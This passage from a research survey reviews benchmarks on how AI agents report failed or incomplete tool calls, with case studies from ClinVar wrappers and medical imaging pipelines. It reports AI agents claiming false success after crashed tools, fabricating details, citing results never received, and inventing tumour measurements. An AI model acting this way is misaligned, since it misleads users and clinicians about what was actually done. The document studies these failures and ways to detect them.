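where *u* is the user's request, *o* the record of the failed tool call, *e* the evidence needed to complete the task, *r* a possible way to recover and *h* the help that the model can still give. The model receives only *u* and *o*. A claim is unsupported if it needs evidence in *e* that doesn't appear in *o*. If the program that runs a set of tests has crashed, for example, the model can report the crash and suggest a fix, but it can't claim that the tests passed.

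False success is an unsupported claim that an action or task succeeded. Fabricated detail is specific content, such as a number or quotation, that depends on evidence the model never received. Human annotators scored responses for false success, fabricated detail and usefulness.

Six models answered each task twice under three policies. The baseline asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The transparency instruction also prohibited unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose the limitation. The evidence contract required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table shows the percentage of responses with false success.

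| Model | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| All six | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

Fabricated detail fell in the same way, from 28.3% to 14.3% and then 0.8%. Useful responses rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and 98.8%.

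User pressure probably explains most of why the baseline result seems to contradict the finding that models report a signalled failure honestly. For the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3), false success was already close to zero on the neutral, urgent and expected-answer tasks. It reached 85% when the user forced a choice and was also high when the user asked for concealment. Forced-choice tasks are a fifth of the benchmark but account for about 60% of these models' false successes. The overall rate of 22.8% therefore depends heavily on the share of such tasks in the benchmark, and it isn't an estimate of how often agents mislead ordinary users.

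The tasks under each kind of pressure also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Running the same failed call with and without the forced choice would be a better test.

The evidence contract changes both the instructions and the format, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The annotators weren't shown which policy produced a response, but they could often have guessed from the four fields. The study also reports no measure of agreement between annotators. Still, the fall from 22.8% to 0.8% is too large to dismiss easily. The status line in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* had a similar effect, and both methods give the model a specific place to report failure.

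### When the tool contradicts the model's memory

A model can also misreport the result of a tool that works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 1,000 tasks in medicine, finance, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a different value from the one the model probably remembers. For example, a drug database might give a half-life of nine hours when the model's training data suggests six. If the model answers "six", it has probably ignored the tool. The other 250 are control tasks that the model should answer without a tool.

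Soni sorts the failures on the 750 tool tasks into three kinds. The model may skip the tool, ignore the returned value, or make up information that the tool didn't return. A fixed set of rules and two language models each label every response, and Soni uses the majority label. The three labellers agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.693, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

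The leaderboard covers 19 models. The table shows results for five of them, in per cent of the tool tasks.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the value | Added invented information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 |
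| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 |

Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. After calling a tool, Grok-4.3 ignored the returned value about 2% of the time, compared with about 38% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The "skipped" category combines failures that differ in seriousness. Two models outside the leaderboard, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no valid tool calls on these tasks but sometimes named a tool as the source of a plausible value. Soni counts this as skipping, the same label an answer openly based on memory would get. The false citation is much worse for a user. The harness may have failed to read some of Mistral-7B's calls, but the model still cited a result it never received.

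ToolFailBench rewards agents for trusting a tool's output, but that trust is sometimes misplaced. If a UNI or PathFinder wrapper returns a wrong value, the user needs an agent that questions it. When a result is surprising, a good answer would give the value, name the tool and point out the conflict with what the model expected. ToolFailBench measures whether the tool's value appears in the answer, but it doesn't separately score whether the agent points out the conflict.

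### Whether refusing earns a good score

An agent that answers every request with "the tool failed" never invents a result, but it is useless. The three benchmarks differ in how well they avoid rewarding such an agent. The table shows how two fixed answers would probably score.

| Fixed answer | Sethi and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Soni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The tool failed. Please try again." | Honest every time | No false success, and often useful | Fails every task |
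| "I'm not allowed to share that." | Mostly dishonest | No false success, but mostly unhelpful | Fails every task |

Sethi and colleagues penalise a refusal that gives a false reason, but an agent that always blames the tool avoids the penalty because the tool fails in every trial. Zhu and colleagues also record over-refusal, usefulness and whether the model suggests a workable next step. A blank refusal would score poorly on these measures, but a standard apology with a sensible suggestion could still score well. The evidence contract requires a next action, which may partly explain why annotators found 98.8% of its responses useful.

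ToolFailBench has the strongest guard against false reports of failure because its tools always work. An agent that reports a failure either hasn't called the tool or has ignored the value it returned. The control tasks test for the opposite habit, calling a tool every time. Llama 3.1 70B called a tool on 77.73% of them, while most of the other models almost never did. Because no tool fails, ToolFailBench can't measure whether agents report real failures honestly.

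A better benchmark would give the agent each question twice, once with a good tool result and once with a bad one, and measure how often the agent claims success after a failure and failure after a success. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such comparison, so it is unknown how often their evidence contract leads agents to claim failure when the tools worked. The same is unknown for Sethi and colleagues' status line.

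False alarms could matter because most tool calls succeed. If a tool fails in 20 of 1,000 calls, the status line would prevent about three dishonest answers at the rates for the deployment prompt. If it also made the agent wrongly report failure after 1% of the 980 successful calls, it would cause about ten false alarms. The trade-off might still be worthwhile, since a false alarm usually does less harm than an invented laboratory result, but someone needs to measure it.

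### How far the findings apply to science and medicine

None of the three benchmarks runs a domain model. The closest examples are the fictional medical-results system used by Sethi and colleagues and Soni's medical tools, which look up drugs, laboratory references and guidelines. Their findings probably apply best to scientific and medical databases, which also return short, readable values.

Failures are harder for an agent to spot in a domain model's output. An agent can recognise "#Zx!!" as a bad haemoglobin reading, but it can't tell when a UNI vector came from a network with random weights. If the result looks normal and the status is "success", prompting the agent to be honest won't help, so the wrapper has to detect the failure.

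A successful result can also look like a failure. For example, TM-Bench's MedSAM tool returns an empty dictionary after saving its mask. The added prompt from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* lists an empty result as a reason to write "FAILED", so an agent that followed it literally would report a good segmentation as a failure. For tools like this, the wrapper should return the path and size of the saved file, and the prompt should explain what a normal result looks like.

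Models could fabricate results more often in science because they may already know a plausible answer. Sethi and colleagues use fictional accounts and patients, so the model has no real value to recall. But if ESMFold fails on human haemoglobin, a model may know enough about the protein to describe its structure convincingly. ToolFailBench tests cases where a model's memory competes with a tool's output, but only with working tools. None of the three benchmarks systematically combines a failed tool with a question whose answer the model already knows.

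Forced choices are common in medicine too. A doctor may ask an agent whether a tissue sample is benign or malignant after the classifier has crashed. The 85% rate comes from general tasks and shouldn't be expected to match the rate in a clinic, but the situations are similar enough that the medical case should be tested separately.

Scientific runs also often succeed only in part. If a feature extractor processes 488 of 500 slides, neither "OK" nor "FAILED" describes the result accurately. A truthful report has to include the number of missing slides, which the agent can give only if the wrapper returns it. Zhu and colleagues leave partial success out of their benchmark.

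## Successful calls that return incomplete information

A wrapper that processes 488 of 500 slides and returns "success" without mentioning the other 12 has failed silently. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns a result insufficient for the task, when nothing adequately discloses the problem to the agent or the user. In the paper's example, a database has 10,000 matching records but returns only the first 1,000, and the agent presents these as "the records".

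### Silent failures and other faults

*Source code for tooluniverse.clinvar_tool*, from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group behind ToolUniverse, describes an example in a comment. The tool searches ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease. An agent looking for G12C variants in the cancer gene KRAS might have sent `gene: "KRAS"` and `variant: "G12C"`. The wrapper ignored the second argument because the schema called it `variant_name`. The search then returned all 599 KRAS variants instead of the two that matched, with no warning.

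If the search had crashed, the agent would have received an error and could have tried again. The 599 variants are real, so this failure also differs from a false success report, in which the wrapper or the agent reports a result that doesn't exist. Nor is it a wrong prediction, because that error comes from the model itself.

A call is harder to classify when it returns a false success status with a message that discloses the problem. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.chipatlas_tool* shows an earlier wrapper for ChIP-Atlas, a collection of experiments on where proteins bind to DNA. When an agent requested an enrichment analysis, the wrapper ran nothing and returned "success" with a message to submit the data through a web form. An agent that read the message could still report that the analysis had not been run.

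The definition also covers results that a tool has altered, so a UNI wrapper that skips the colour rescaling would qualify. But most of the failures that Singh and colleagues found involve missing information. These can be harder to notice than the unusable return values that Sethi and colleagues simulated, because a list of 1,000 good records looks fine even when other records are missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to agents that accept faulty data without detecting a problem.

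### The ToolUniverse platform

*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform that had more than 2,700 scientific tools by July 2026. The platform hides most of the work of connecting to a database or model from the agent. The agent describes what it needs, a search module suggests tools, and another module checks the arguments, runs the chosen tool and returns the result or an error message. Machine-learning models usually run on separate servers because they need special hardware.

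Every tool must pass automated tests and a human review before it is added to the platform. The reviewers check that a wrapper around an official database returns the same records as the database, and that a wrapper around a published method reproduces the published behaviour on reference inputs. The database check could miss a silent failure, because a wrapper can return the right records but leave out a field in each one.

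Gao and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 on 60 biomedical database questions, and ToolUniverse raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 78.3%. But the benchmark scores only the final answer, so it can't show whether a correct answer came from complete results.

### How the audit worked

Singh and colleagues used ToolUniverse as a test environment and began with a random sample of 63 resources, which had more than 285 wrappers in total. For each resource, they collected the user manuals, release notes, bug reports, descriptions of the website, and documentation for the application programming interface (API), which other programs use to query the resource. A coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash searched this material for disagreements between the website, the API and the wrapper, and each disagreement became a candidate failure.

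They then generated queries to test whether the candidate failure would occur in practice, using real identifiers and avoiding hints about the problem. In one query, they asked the agent for the disorder score of each amino acid in a particular protein, an explanation of what the scores meant for the whole protein, and a list of every field the tool returned. They didn't ask the agent to check whether the output was complete, because that could have changed the behaviour under study.

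A second agent, running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, answered the queries with ToolUniverse, and the coding agent judged the results. If the first run confirmed the failure, four more queries tested the same fault; otherwise, two more did. Two authors then checked 198 test cases from 15 resources by hand, repeated the calls themselves, and confirmed 91 failures.

### Where the failures started

Singh and colleagues divide the path from a scientific resource to the agent's answer into seven places where a failure can start.

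| Starting point | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The resource itself | AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, lists a genome database among its habitats |
| The API lacks a whole function | ChIP-Atlas compares binding sites between samples on its website, but programs can't request this |
| The API lacks part of a function | AMPSphere's website shows how likely a peptide is to kill microbes or damage blood cells, but its API omits both numbers |
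| No wrapper covers a function of the API | AMPSphere's API gives totals for the whole database, but ToolUniverse has no tool for them |
| A wrapper covers only part of a function | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, drops the measures of genome quality |
| The agent can't use the output | A result is too long for the model's input |
| The agent misinterprets the output | The agent treats a statistical score as a raw count |

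Of the 91 failures, 52 came from the API and 25 from the wrapper. Singh and colleagues couldn't assign three, and they confirmed no case of output that the agent couldn't use, so the remaining 11 came from the resources themselves or the agent's interpretation. Missing data or fields were the most common type of problem (38 occurrences), followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking (20).

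The exact split is uncertain because some labels don't fit the definitions. In one case, the wrapper for a collection of electron-microscope data left out the datasets belonging to each deposit. Singh and colleagues label this a misinterpretation by the agent, but the agent never received the information. In another, they attribute a missing KEGG function to the wrapper, although the API doesn't offer it either.

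An early fault can also become more serious later, which Singh and colleagues call silent amplification. A wrapper for EMDB, an archive of molecular structures from electron microscopy, returns at most 1,000 entries per search, while the archive has more than 61,000. This cap does little harm if the agent calls the results a sample, but if the agent says that truncated results include every matching structure, that claim is false. Singh and colleagues observed that the agent usually disclosed explicit failures, such as an unavailable API, but often didn't disclose that results might be truncated.

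### The field missing from ClinVar

Laboratories and expert groups submit their own classifications of a variant to ClinVar, which combines them into an aggregate classification. NCBI, the US centre that runs ClinVar, explains in *Representation of classifications in ClinVar* that an expert panel's classification becomes the aggregate regardless of what individual laboratories have submitted, unless an official practice guideline outranks it.

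This invented example shows why that matters:

| Submitter | Classification | Contributes to the aggregate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert panel | Benign | Yes |
| Laboratory A | Pathogenic | No |
| Laboratory B | Pathogenic | No |
| Laboratory C | Pathogenic | No |

ClinVar's aggregate classification would be "benign". Its API returns the information in the last column, but the audited wrapper, `ClinVar_get_submitted_records`, dropped it. An agent would then see three submissions for "pathogenic" and one for "benign", and might tell a doctor that most of the evidence points to disease. An agent that knew ClinVar's rules could avoid the mistake by checking who had reviewed each submission, but nothing in the result would indicate that it should.

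The usual tests would miss this fault because the call succeeds, the list has the right length, and every value matches ClinVar. A test that compares values would catch the fault only if the expected output included the missing field.

The wrapper's current documentation, Zitnik Lab's *Clinvar Submitted Tools*, lists the field among the outputs. Singh and colleagues had also found the patient's age, sex and clinical features missing, and the documentation lists these as outputs too, where the submitter supplied them.

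### The misread score from ChIP-Atlas

In the ChIP-Atlas case, the agent received the number but misunderstood its scale. A program called MACS2 finds peaks, the stretches of DNA where a protein seems to bind, and gives each one a score based on its q-value. The q-value estimates the share of false positives among peaks at least that strong. MACS3's *narrowPeak format*, the documentation for the program's successor, gives the same formula that ChIP-Atlas uses:

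score = −10 · log₁₀(*q*)

A score of 500 therefore means that *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent read it as a raw count, as if 500 pieces of DNA had been found at that site. On that reading, a peak scoring 500 would also seem five times as strong as one scoring 100, but its q-value is smaller by a factor of 10⁴⁰.

Singh and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent because ChIP-Atlas documents the formula. But if the formula wasn't in the conversation history, the agent had to remember it or look it up, and a better tool description could have prevented the mistake.

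Zitnik Lab's *Chipatlas Tools* now gives the formula for the score used to rank a protein's target genes. It warns that the score isn't a count or a probability and shouldn't be compared with another ChIP-Atlas tool's 1-to-9 score. The description of the tool that links to peak files, the kind of file the audited agent had been reading, still mentions MACS2 scores without explaining them.

### What the numbers can and can't show

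Of the 198 test cases, 91 (46%) were confirmed as failures. Every test case began as a suspected failure, so this figure measures how often the suspicion was right, not how often ToolUniverse calls fail silently, as Singh and colleagues also point out. They describe the choice of the 15 resources once as random and once as based on documented candidate failures. If the second account is right, the selection favoured resources with known problems.

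The search method also affects where the failures seem to start. Comparing a website with an API and a wrapper is a good way to find missing functions and fields, but it rarely shows how an agent might misunderstand a complete result. The small number of agent errors is therefore weak evidence that agents interpret results well. The test also used only one agent setup, with a small model and mostly one tool at a time. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes or notice more gaps, but it couldn't read a field the wrapper removed unless it found another way to get the data.

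It is less clear whether all 91 cases were silent. A missing API function is a limitation, but the third condition isn't met if the agent tells the user it can't perform the analysis. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that silence is harder to establish than an explicit error.

The audit is much stronger evidence that these faults exist and that ordinary success checks miss them. Comments in Zitnik Lab's ClinVar code independently support this. At one point, a search for variants of "uncertain significance", ClinVar's largest category with more than two million records, returned nothing because the wrapper used the wrong internal name for the category. A search for variants in the gene RPE65 linked to "Lebers congenital amaurosis" returned one record, while the correct spelling, "Leber", returned 996. After the misspelled disease search found nothing, the wrapper had searched for the phrase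 anywhere in a record, without reporting the change.

### Contextual reliability

Singh and colleagues propose judging tools by their contextual reliability, meaning how well the whole chain, from the resource to the agent's answer, preserves and communicates the information the user needs to support a conclusion. That information includes the source of a claim, the scope of a search, and qualifiers such as the species or the strength of the evidence.

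A tool's reliability depends on the question. The old ClinVar wrapper was adequate for finding out which laboratories had classified a variant, but not which classifications determined the aggregate. A single pass rate for the wrapper would hide this difference.

For now, the concept is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Singh and colleagues list ten dimensions, including completeness, attribution and fitness for the intended purpose, but give no formula for combining them. Two evaluators could also disagree about how much information a conclusion needs.

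### What carries over to domain models

All 15 resources are databases or registries, though some also offer analysis functions. Applying the results to wrappers for models such as MedSAM or ESMFold is therefore an inference, and some findings carry over better than others.

Fields dropped from a tool's output are the problem most likely to carry over to scientific and medical tools. A segmentation network typically computes a probability for each pixel, and the code then makes a mask from the pixels above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, pixels at 0.52 and 0.98 look identical in the mask. If the wrapper saves only the mask, a doctor measuring a tumour can't tell which parts of its edge are uncertain. The same mask may still be adequate for finding the slice in which the tumour appears.

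In one of Gao and colleagues' case studies, an agent investigating BLM, a protein that repairs DNA, retrieved the structure predicted by AlphaFold. The tool also returned an average confidence score of 60.5 out of 100, which reflected unreliable stretches between the well-predicted parts. The agent then found laboratory structures of the protein's core and recommended using those for drug design. If the tool had returned only the predicted coordinates, the agent would have had less reason to look further.

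Limits on input or output could cause a similar problem. The ESMFold wrapper from *Code2MCP* returns an error when a protein is too long. If a wrapper instead shortened the sequence without reporting it, it would return a valid structure for only part of the protein.

API failures probably make up a smaller share for a wrapper that runs UNI on a local machine, because many of them come from differences between a database's website and its API, and the wrapper has neither. The closest equivalent is the difference between everything the network computes and what the repository's code returns.

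### Testing for completeness and disclosure

A completeness test needs a query with more matches than the tool returns at once, because a search with 12 matches can't show whether results are capped at 1,000. Let *N* be the number of matches according to the original source. The wrapper passes if it returns *N* records, or if its output labels the result as partial and includes the value of *N*. If it returns results in pages, the test should also collect every page and check that together they contain *N* different records.

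Zitnik Lab's current tool for finding ClinVar variants in a region of the genome provides most of the information needed for such a test. It reports the total number of candidates, the number it checked, and whether the search was truncated. According to its description, an empty list from a truncated search doesn't prove that the region has no variants.

Filters need their own tests. Adding G12C to the KRAS search should return a subset of the gene's variants, and the test should fail if the tool returns all 599. An argument with an unknown name should produce an error or a notice that the tool ignored it. If a filter returns nothing, testers should compare the result with a search known to have matches. Developers should keep running these tests after a repair, because one fix can cause another silent failure. ClinVar's search doesn't recognise "BRCA-2", so the wrapper's developers once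 removed hyphens from all gene names. This fixed searches for BRCA2 but broke searches for HLA-B, whose official name has a hyphen.

An evaluator can check whether qualifiers are lost by comparing the source's raw response with the wrapper's output and then with the agent's report. The wrapper can leave out fields, but its documentation should list which ones. The best test records are ones where the qualifier changes the answer, such as a ClinVar variant on which an expert panel overrules several laboratories. For a segmentation tool, the evaluator could use a blurred scan and check that the agent tells the user about the low confidence.

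The last test checks whether the agent tells the user about a limit that the tool has disclosed, for example with a `truncated` flag. The evaluator should ask an ordinary question that doesn't mention completeness, once with a full result, to catch false alarms, and once with a partial one. For the partial run with the slide extractor, the evaluator would corrupt 12 of the 500 files, then check that the wrapper names those files and that the agent reports 488 processed slides.

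## Running several imaging tools in sequence

Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether a brain tumour has grown since the last MRI scan. The agent has to align the new scan with the old one, outline the tumour on both, measure the outlines and compare the results. Each tool after the first uses the output of an earlier one. If the alignment goes wrong, the later tools usually still run, and the doctor gets a number that may be wrong.

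### What has to survive each step

An agent can easily lose track of a location when it moves from one tool to another. 3D Slicer, a widely used program for viewing and analysing medical scans, uses RAS coordinates, which give a point's distance in millimetres towards the patient's right, front and head. In one logged run, position (250, 450) on a screenshot corresponded to the RAS point (100.6, 46.9, −265.9). The screenshot position identifies that point only for the scan, slice and zoom displayed at the time. If the agent scrolls before it converts the position, it gets a different point in the body.

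The agent also has to pass the correct file from one tool to the next. A language model often sees only the scans' names, not the scans. A patient with four types of MRI scan from two dates has eight files, and aligned copies add more. The name of an aligned copy, such as `FOLLOWUP__week-024__CT1__aligned`, may differ from the original's by only one word, and a tool that takes a scan as input will accept either file.

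The third requirement is alignment. Registration tools compute a transform, a rule for moving one scan so that the same anatomy lies at the same coordinates as in another scan. The scan does not move until another tool applies the transform, and the agent has to use the moved scan from then on.

### How errors compound

If each step works 95% of the time, the chance that five steps all work is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For 20 steps it is 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*, given a success rate of *p* per step:

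*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For an even chance of success, *H* is about 14 steps when *p* is 0.95 and 69 when *p* is 0.99.

The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration. Steps are not independent when the same cause affects several of them. Suppose 5% of scans are so blurred that every tool fails on them, and every tool works on the rest. Each tool still works 95% of the time, but the whole sequence also works 95% of the time, not the 77% the formula gives.

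*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a version that holds with or without independence:

*P*(all *T* steps succeed) = *q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₜ

Here *T* is the last step, and each *q* is the probability that its step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. For the blurred scans, *q*₁ is 0.95 and every later *q* is 1.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) draws a different conclusion about correlated errors. It found that agents' reliability fell faster on longer tasks than independent errors would predict, and it attributes this to positive correlation between the errors. But if each step's success rate stays fixed, positive correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so more runs have no errors at all. A faster decline more likely means that later steps are harder or that the agent gets worse as the run goes on.

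Sinha and colleagues found evidence of the second effect. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in that test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers filled the history with correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. Accuracy dropped further when the history contained mistakes, although these had little effect on newer models that reason before answering. Only the drop with a correct history affects the chance of a flawless run, because a run with an earlier mistake is already flawed.

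An agent that catches and retries failed steps is more likely to complete the whole sequence. Suppose each step works 95% of the time, a check catches 80% of failures, and a retry also works 95% of the time. The success rate per step then rises from 95% to 98.8%, and the rate for a five-step sequence rises from 77% to 94%.

Agents don't always act on evidence of an earlier error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of general-purpose agent teams. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A sample of failed runs can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests that many errors leave evidence that a check could detect.

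### ABRA and its simulated detectors

When an agent gives a wrong answer about a scan, it may have misused the tools or misread the image. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate these errors. Agents work in a radiology viewer with 21 tools for actions such as scrolling through a scan, changing its contrast, drawing outlines and submitting a report. The 655 tasks range from moving to a given slice to finding a new lesion on a follow-up CT. Ten models attempted each task once.

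Some types of task have two versions. In the real version, the agent looks at a CT scan and outlines a lung nodule, a small lump, by itself. In the oracle version, it has no access to the image data but can call a simulated detector, which returns the experts' outline as if a specialised model had found it. A typical oracle run takes five calls, in which the agent lists the scans, asks the detector for an overview, asks for the outline on one slice, moves to that slice and draws the outline. The agent's main job is to pass the coordinates from one call to the next.

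The outcome score measures how much the agent's outline overlaps the experts', adjusted so that a well-placed circle doesn't score lower than a polygon. The last two columns of the table show how often the agent copied the detector's outlines exactly, first for tasks on one slice and then for nodules that span several slices.

| Model | Outcome, real | Outcome, oracle | Exact copy, one slice (%) | Exact copy, several slices (%) |
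| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 100 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.00 | 0.96 | 82.6 | 47.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 100 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.90 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.16 | 0.69 | 87.0 | 47.6 |

Across the ten models, the outcome ranged from 0.69 to 1.00 with the detector and from 0.00 to 0.25 without it. Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the models can operate the tools but can't see well enough. The outlines GPT-5.4 drew on single-slice tasks support this. They were typically 90 pixels away from the nodule's centre, and a typical nodule was only about 12 pixels wide.

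But besides removing the need to see the nodule, the detector supplies its position in the coordinates that the drawing tool expects. A model that recognised the nodule but gave its position on a different scale would also fail the real version. An easy test would be to have the agent mark a bright dot at a known place on an otherwise blank image, which takes almost no medical skill but requires the same coordinate system.

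Whether an agent copies outlines exactly is better evidence of how well it passes data between tools than its outcome score. When a nodule spans several slices, the agent has to repeat three calls for each slice, and several models that had copied single outlines well then left out slices or altered points. GPT-5.4-nano copied everything correctly in fewer than half of these multi-slice tasks, but its outcome score was 0.96 because a slightly altered outline still overlaps the original. The samples are small, with 23 single-slice and 21 multi-slice tasks, and all the nodules come from nine patients.

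Copying errors also occurred in breast MRI reports. A simulated detector supplied the findings, but Kimi K2.5 changed which part of the breast the lesion was listed in for 62% of reports. It still scored 0.94, because that field counts for only a tenth of the score.

The simulated detector is also never wrong, so an agent that copies its output without checking it gets full marks. A real detector misses some nodules and reports others that aren't there. ABRA can't test whether an agent would notice these errors, and Maksudov and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't capture errors that build up from one stage to the next.

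### MedFlowBench and complete studies

*MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) presents a benchmark, MedFlowBench, and the software it runs on, MedOpenClaw. An agent uses MedOpenClaw to operate 3D Slicer and QuPath (a viewer for pathology slides) through a fixed list of operations. MedOpenClaw logs every call, the state of the viewer and any resulting files. The agent receives a patient's complete study, not a selected image, and has at most 20 rounds of tool calls.

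The benchmark has five tasks. Agents name the type of a brain tumour (495 cases), judge how a brain tumour has responded to treatment (139), describe a lung cancer on paired PET and CT scans (162), classify breast tissue (113) and look for cancer in lymph nodes (550).

MedFlowBench gives each answer two scores. The task score covers only the answer. The strict score gives no credit unless the agent also supplies correct evidence, which a program checks against hidden expert annotations. For the lung task, the agent must give the tumour's position in three viewing directions and a point inside it. For treatment response, the evidence is a set of yes-or-no fields, such as whether the patient has a new lesion.

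| Model | Brain tumour type: task / strict | Lung cancer: task / strict | Treatment response: task / strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.37 / 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.03 | 0.33 / 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 0.18 |

Brain tumours are large and easy to find, so the better models scored only slightly lower when they also had to show where the tumour was. Their answers about the lung rarely came with a correct location. The treatment task has only four possible answers, so random guessing would score 0.25. Even the task scores there are therefore weak evidence of skill.

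These runs used only basic viewing operations, but another experiment also gave agents tools that do part of the analysis. VISTA3D, a model that outlines the tumour in a single call, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of locating lung tumours from 0.21 to 0.48 and its strict score from 0.14 to 0.22. Adding registration, which takes several dependent calls, left Gemini's strict score on treatment response at 0.06, the same as in a separate set of runs without it.

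Part of the reason may be that agents don't finish the sequence. The developers ran one registration case ten times. The agent had to compute the transform, apply it and overlay the two scans to check the result. It completed every step in only three runs. In some of the others, it overlaid a scan it had never aligned.

### A transform on the wrong scan

In one MedFlowBench run, an agent mixed up two valid transforms while comparing a patient's brain scans from weeks 112 and 152. Each week's scans included a CT1 (an MRI taken after an injection of contrast dye) and a FLAIR (an MRI that shows swelling well). The agent reported stable disease, but the correct answer was a complete response to treatment.

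| Step | What happened | Result of a simple check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Register the CT1 scans | The tool created a CT1 transform | Passes |
| 2. Register the FLAIR scans | The tool created a FLAIR transform | Passes |
| 3. Apply the CT1 transform to the later CT1 scan | MedOpenClaw applied the FLAIR transform, and both later scans ended up attached to it | Fails if the check compares the requested transform with the one in use |
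| 4. List the transforms | The list showed no scan under the CT1 transform and two under the FLAIR transform | Fails if the check requires the expected scan under each transform |
| 5. Overlay the scans | The viewer displayed the two FLAIR scans | Passes, because both scans exist |
| 6. Write the report | The agent cited the "registered CT1 volumes" | Fails if the check compares the cited scans with those on display |

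The earliest useful check is at step 3. After applying a transform, the software could check which one is attached to the scan and return an error if it isn't the one the agent requested. Checking only the arguments would miss the fault, because both transforms exist and are valid inputs.

According to the developers' log, the agent requested the right transform and MedOpenClaw applied the wrong one, although the developers describe this as the agent failing to keep track of the software's state. The agent's mistakes came later, when it ignored the list and cited scans that weren't on display.

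Catching the fault might not have changed the diagnosis. All the scans in this task are already aligned to a standard brain, so both transforms may have moved them very little, and the agent could have misjudged the tumour even with the right transform.

### Diameters that no tool measured

In another run, the agent compared scans from weeks 40 and 55 and reported that the tumour had grown by 119%. The tumour had actually shrunk enough to count as a partial response.

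The agent drew a box on a screenshot of each scan and used the tool `image_coords_to_ras` to convert the boxes into RAS coordinates. The tool returns only the centre of a box, not its width or height, but the agent reported diameters of 13.5 × 12.3 mm on the earlier scan and 18.3 × 19.9 mm on the later one.

| Step | What happened | Result of a simple check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Choose the slices | The slices were at 44.5 mm and 58.2 mm | Gives a warning if the check compares their heights |
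| 2. Draw the boxes | The agent used identical screen coordinates on both scans | Passes, because the box is a valid input |
| 3. Convert the boxes | The two centres were about 32 mm apart | Gives a warning if the check compares their positions |
| 4. Report the diameters | The agent gave four lengths that no tool had returned | Fails if every measurement needs a source |
| 5. Calculate the growth | The product of the diameters rose from 166 to 364 mm² | Passes, because the arithmetic is right |

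Since the scans were already aligned to a standard brain, the same tumour should have appeared at roughly the same coordinates in both. A distance of 32 mm between tumours less than 20 mm wide is a good reason to look again, but it doesn't prove a mistake, because a second tumour may have appeared elsewhere.

The software could have stopped the run at step 4 with a simple rule that each reported measurement must be linked to the tool call that produced it, because no tool call produced these four lengths. But no simple check at step 2 could show whether the boxes contained a tumour. That requires an expert's outline, a reliable segmentation model or someone who can read the scan. An agent that drew the same bad boxes and then called a real ruler tool would satisfy the rule and still report a meaningless size.

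### Sound tool calls and wrong answers

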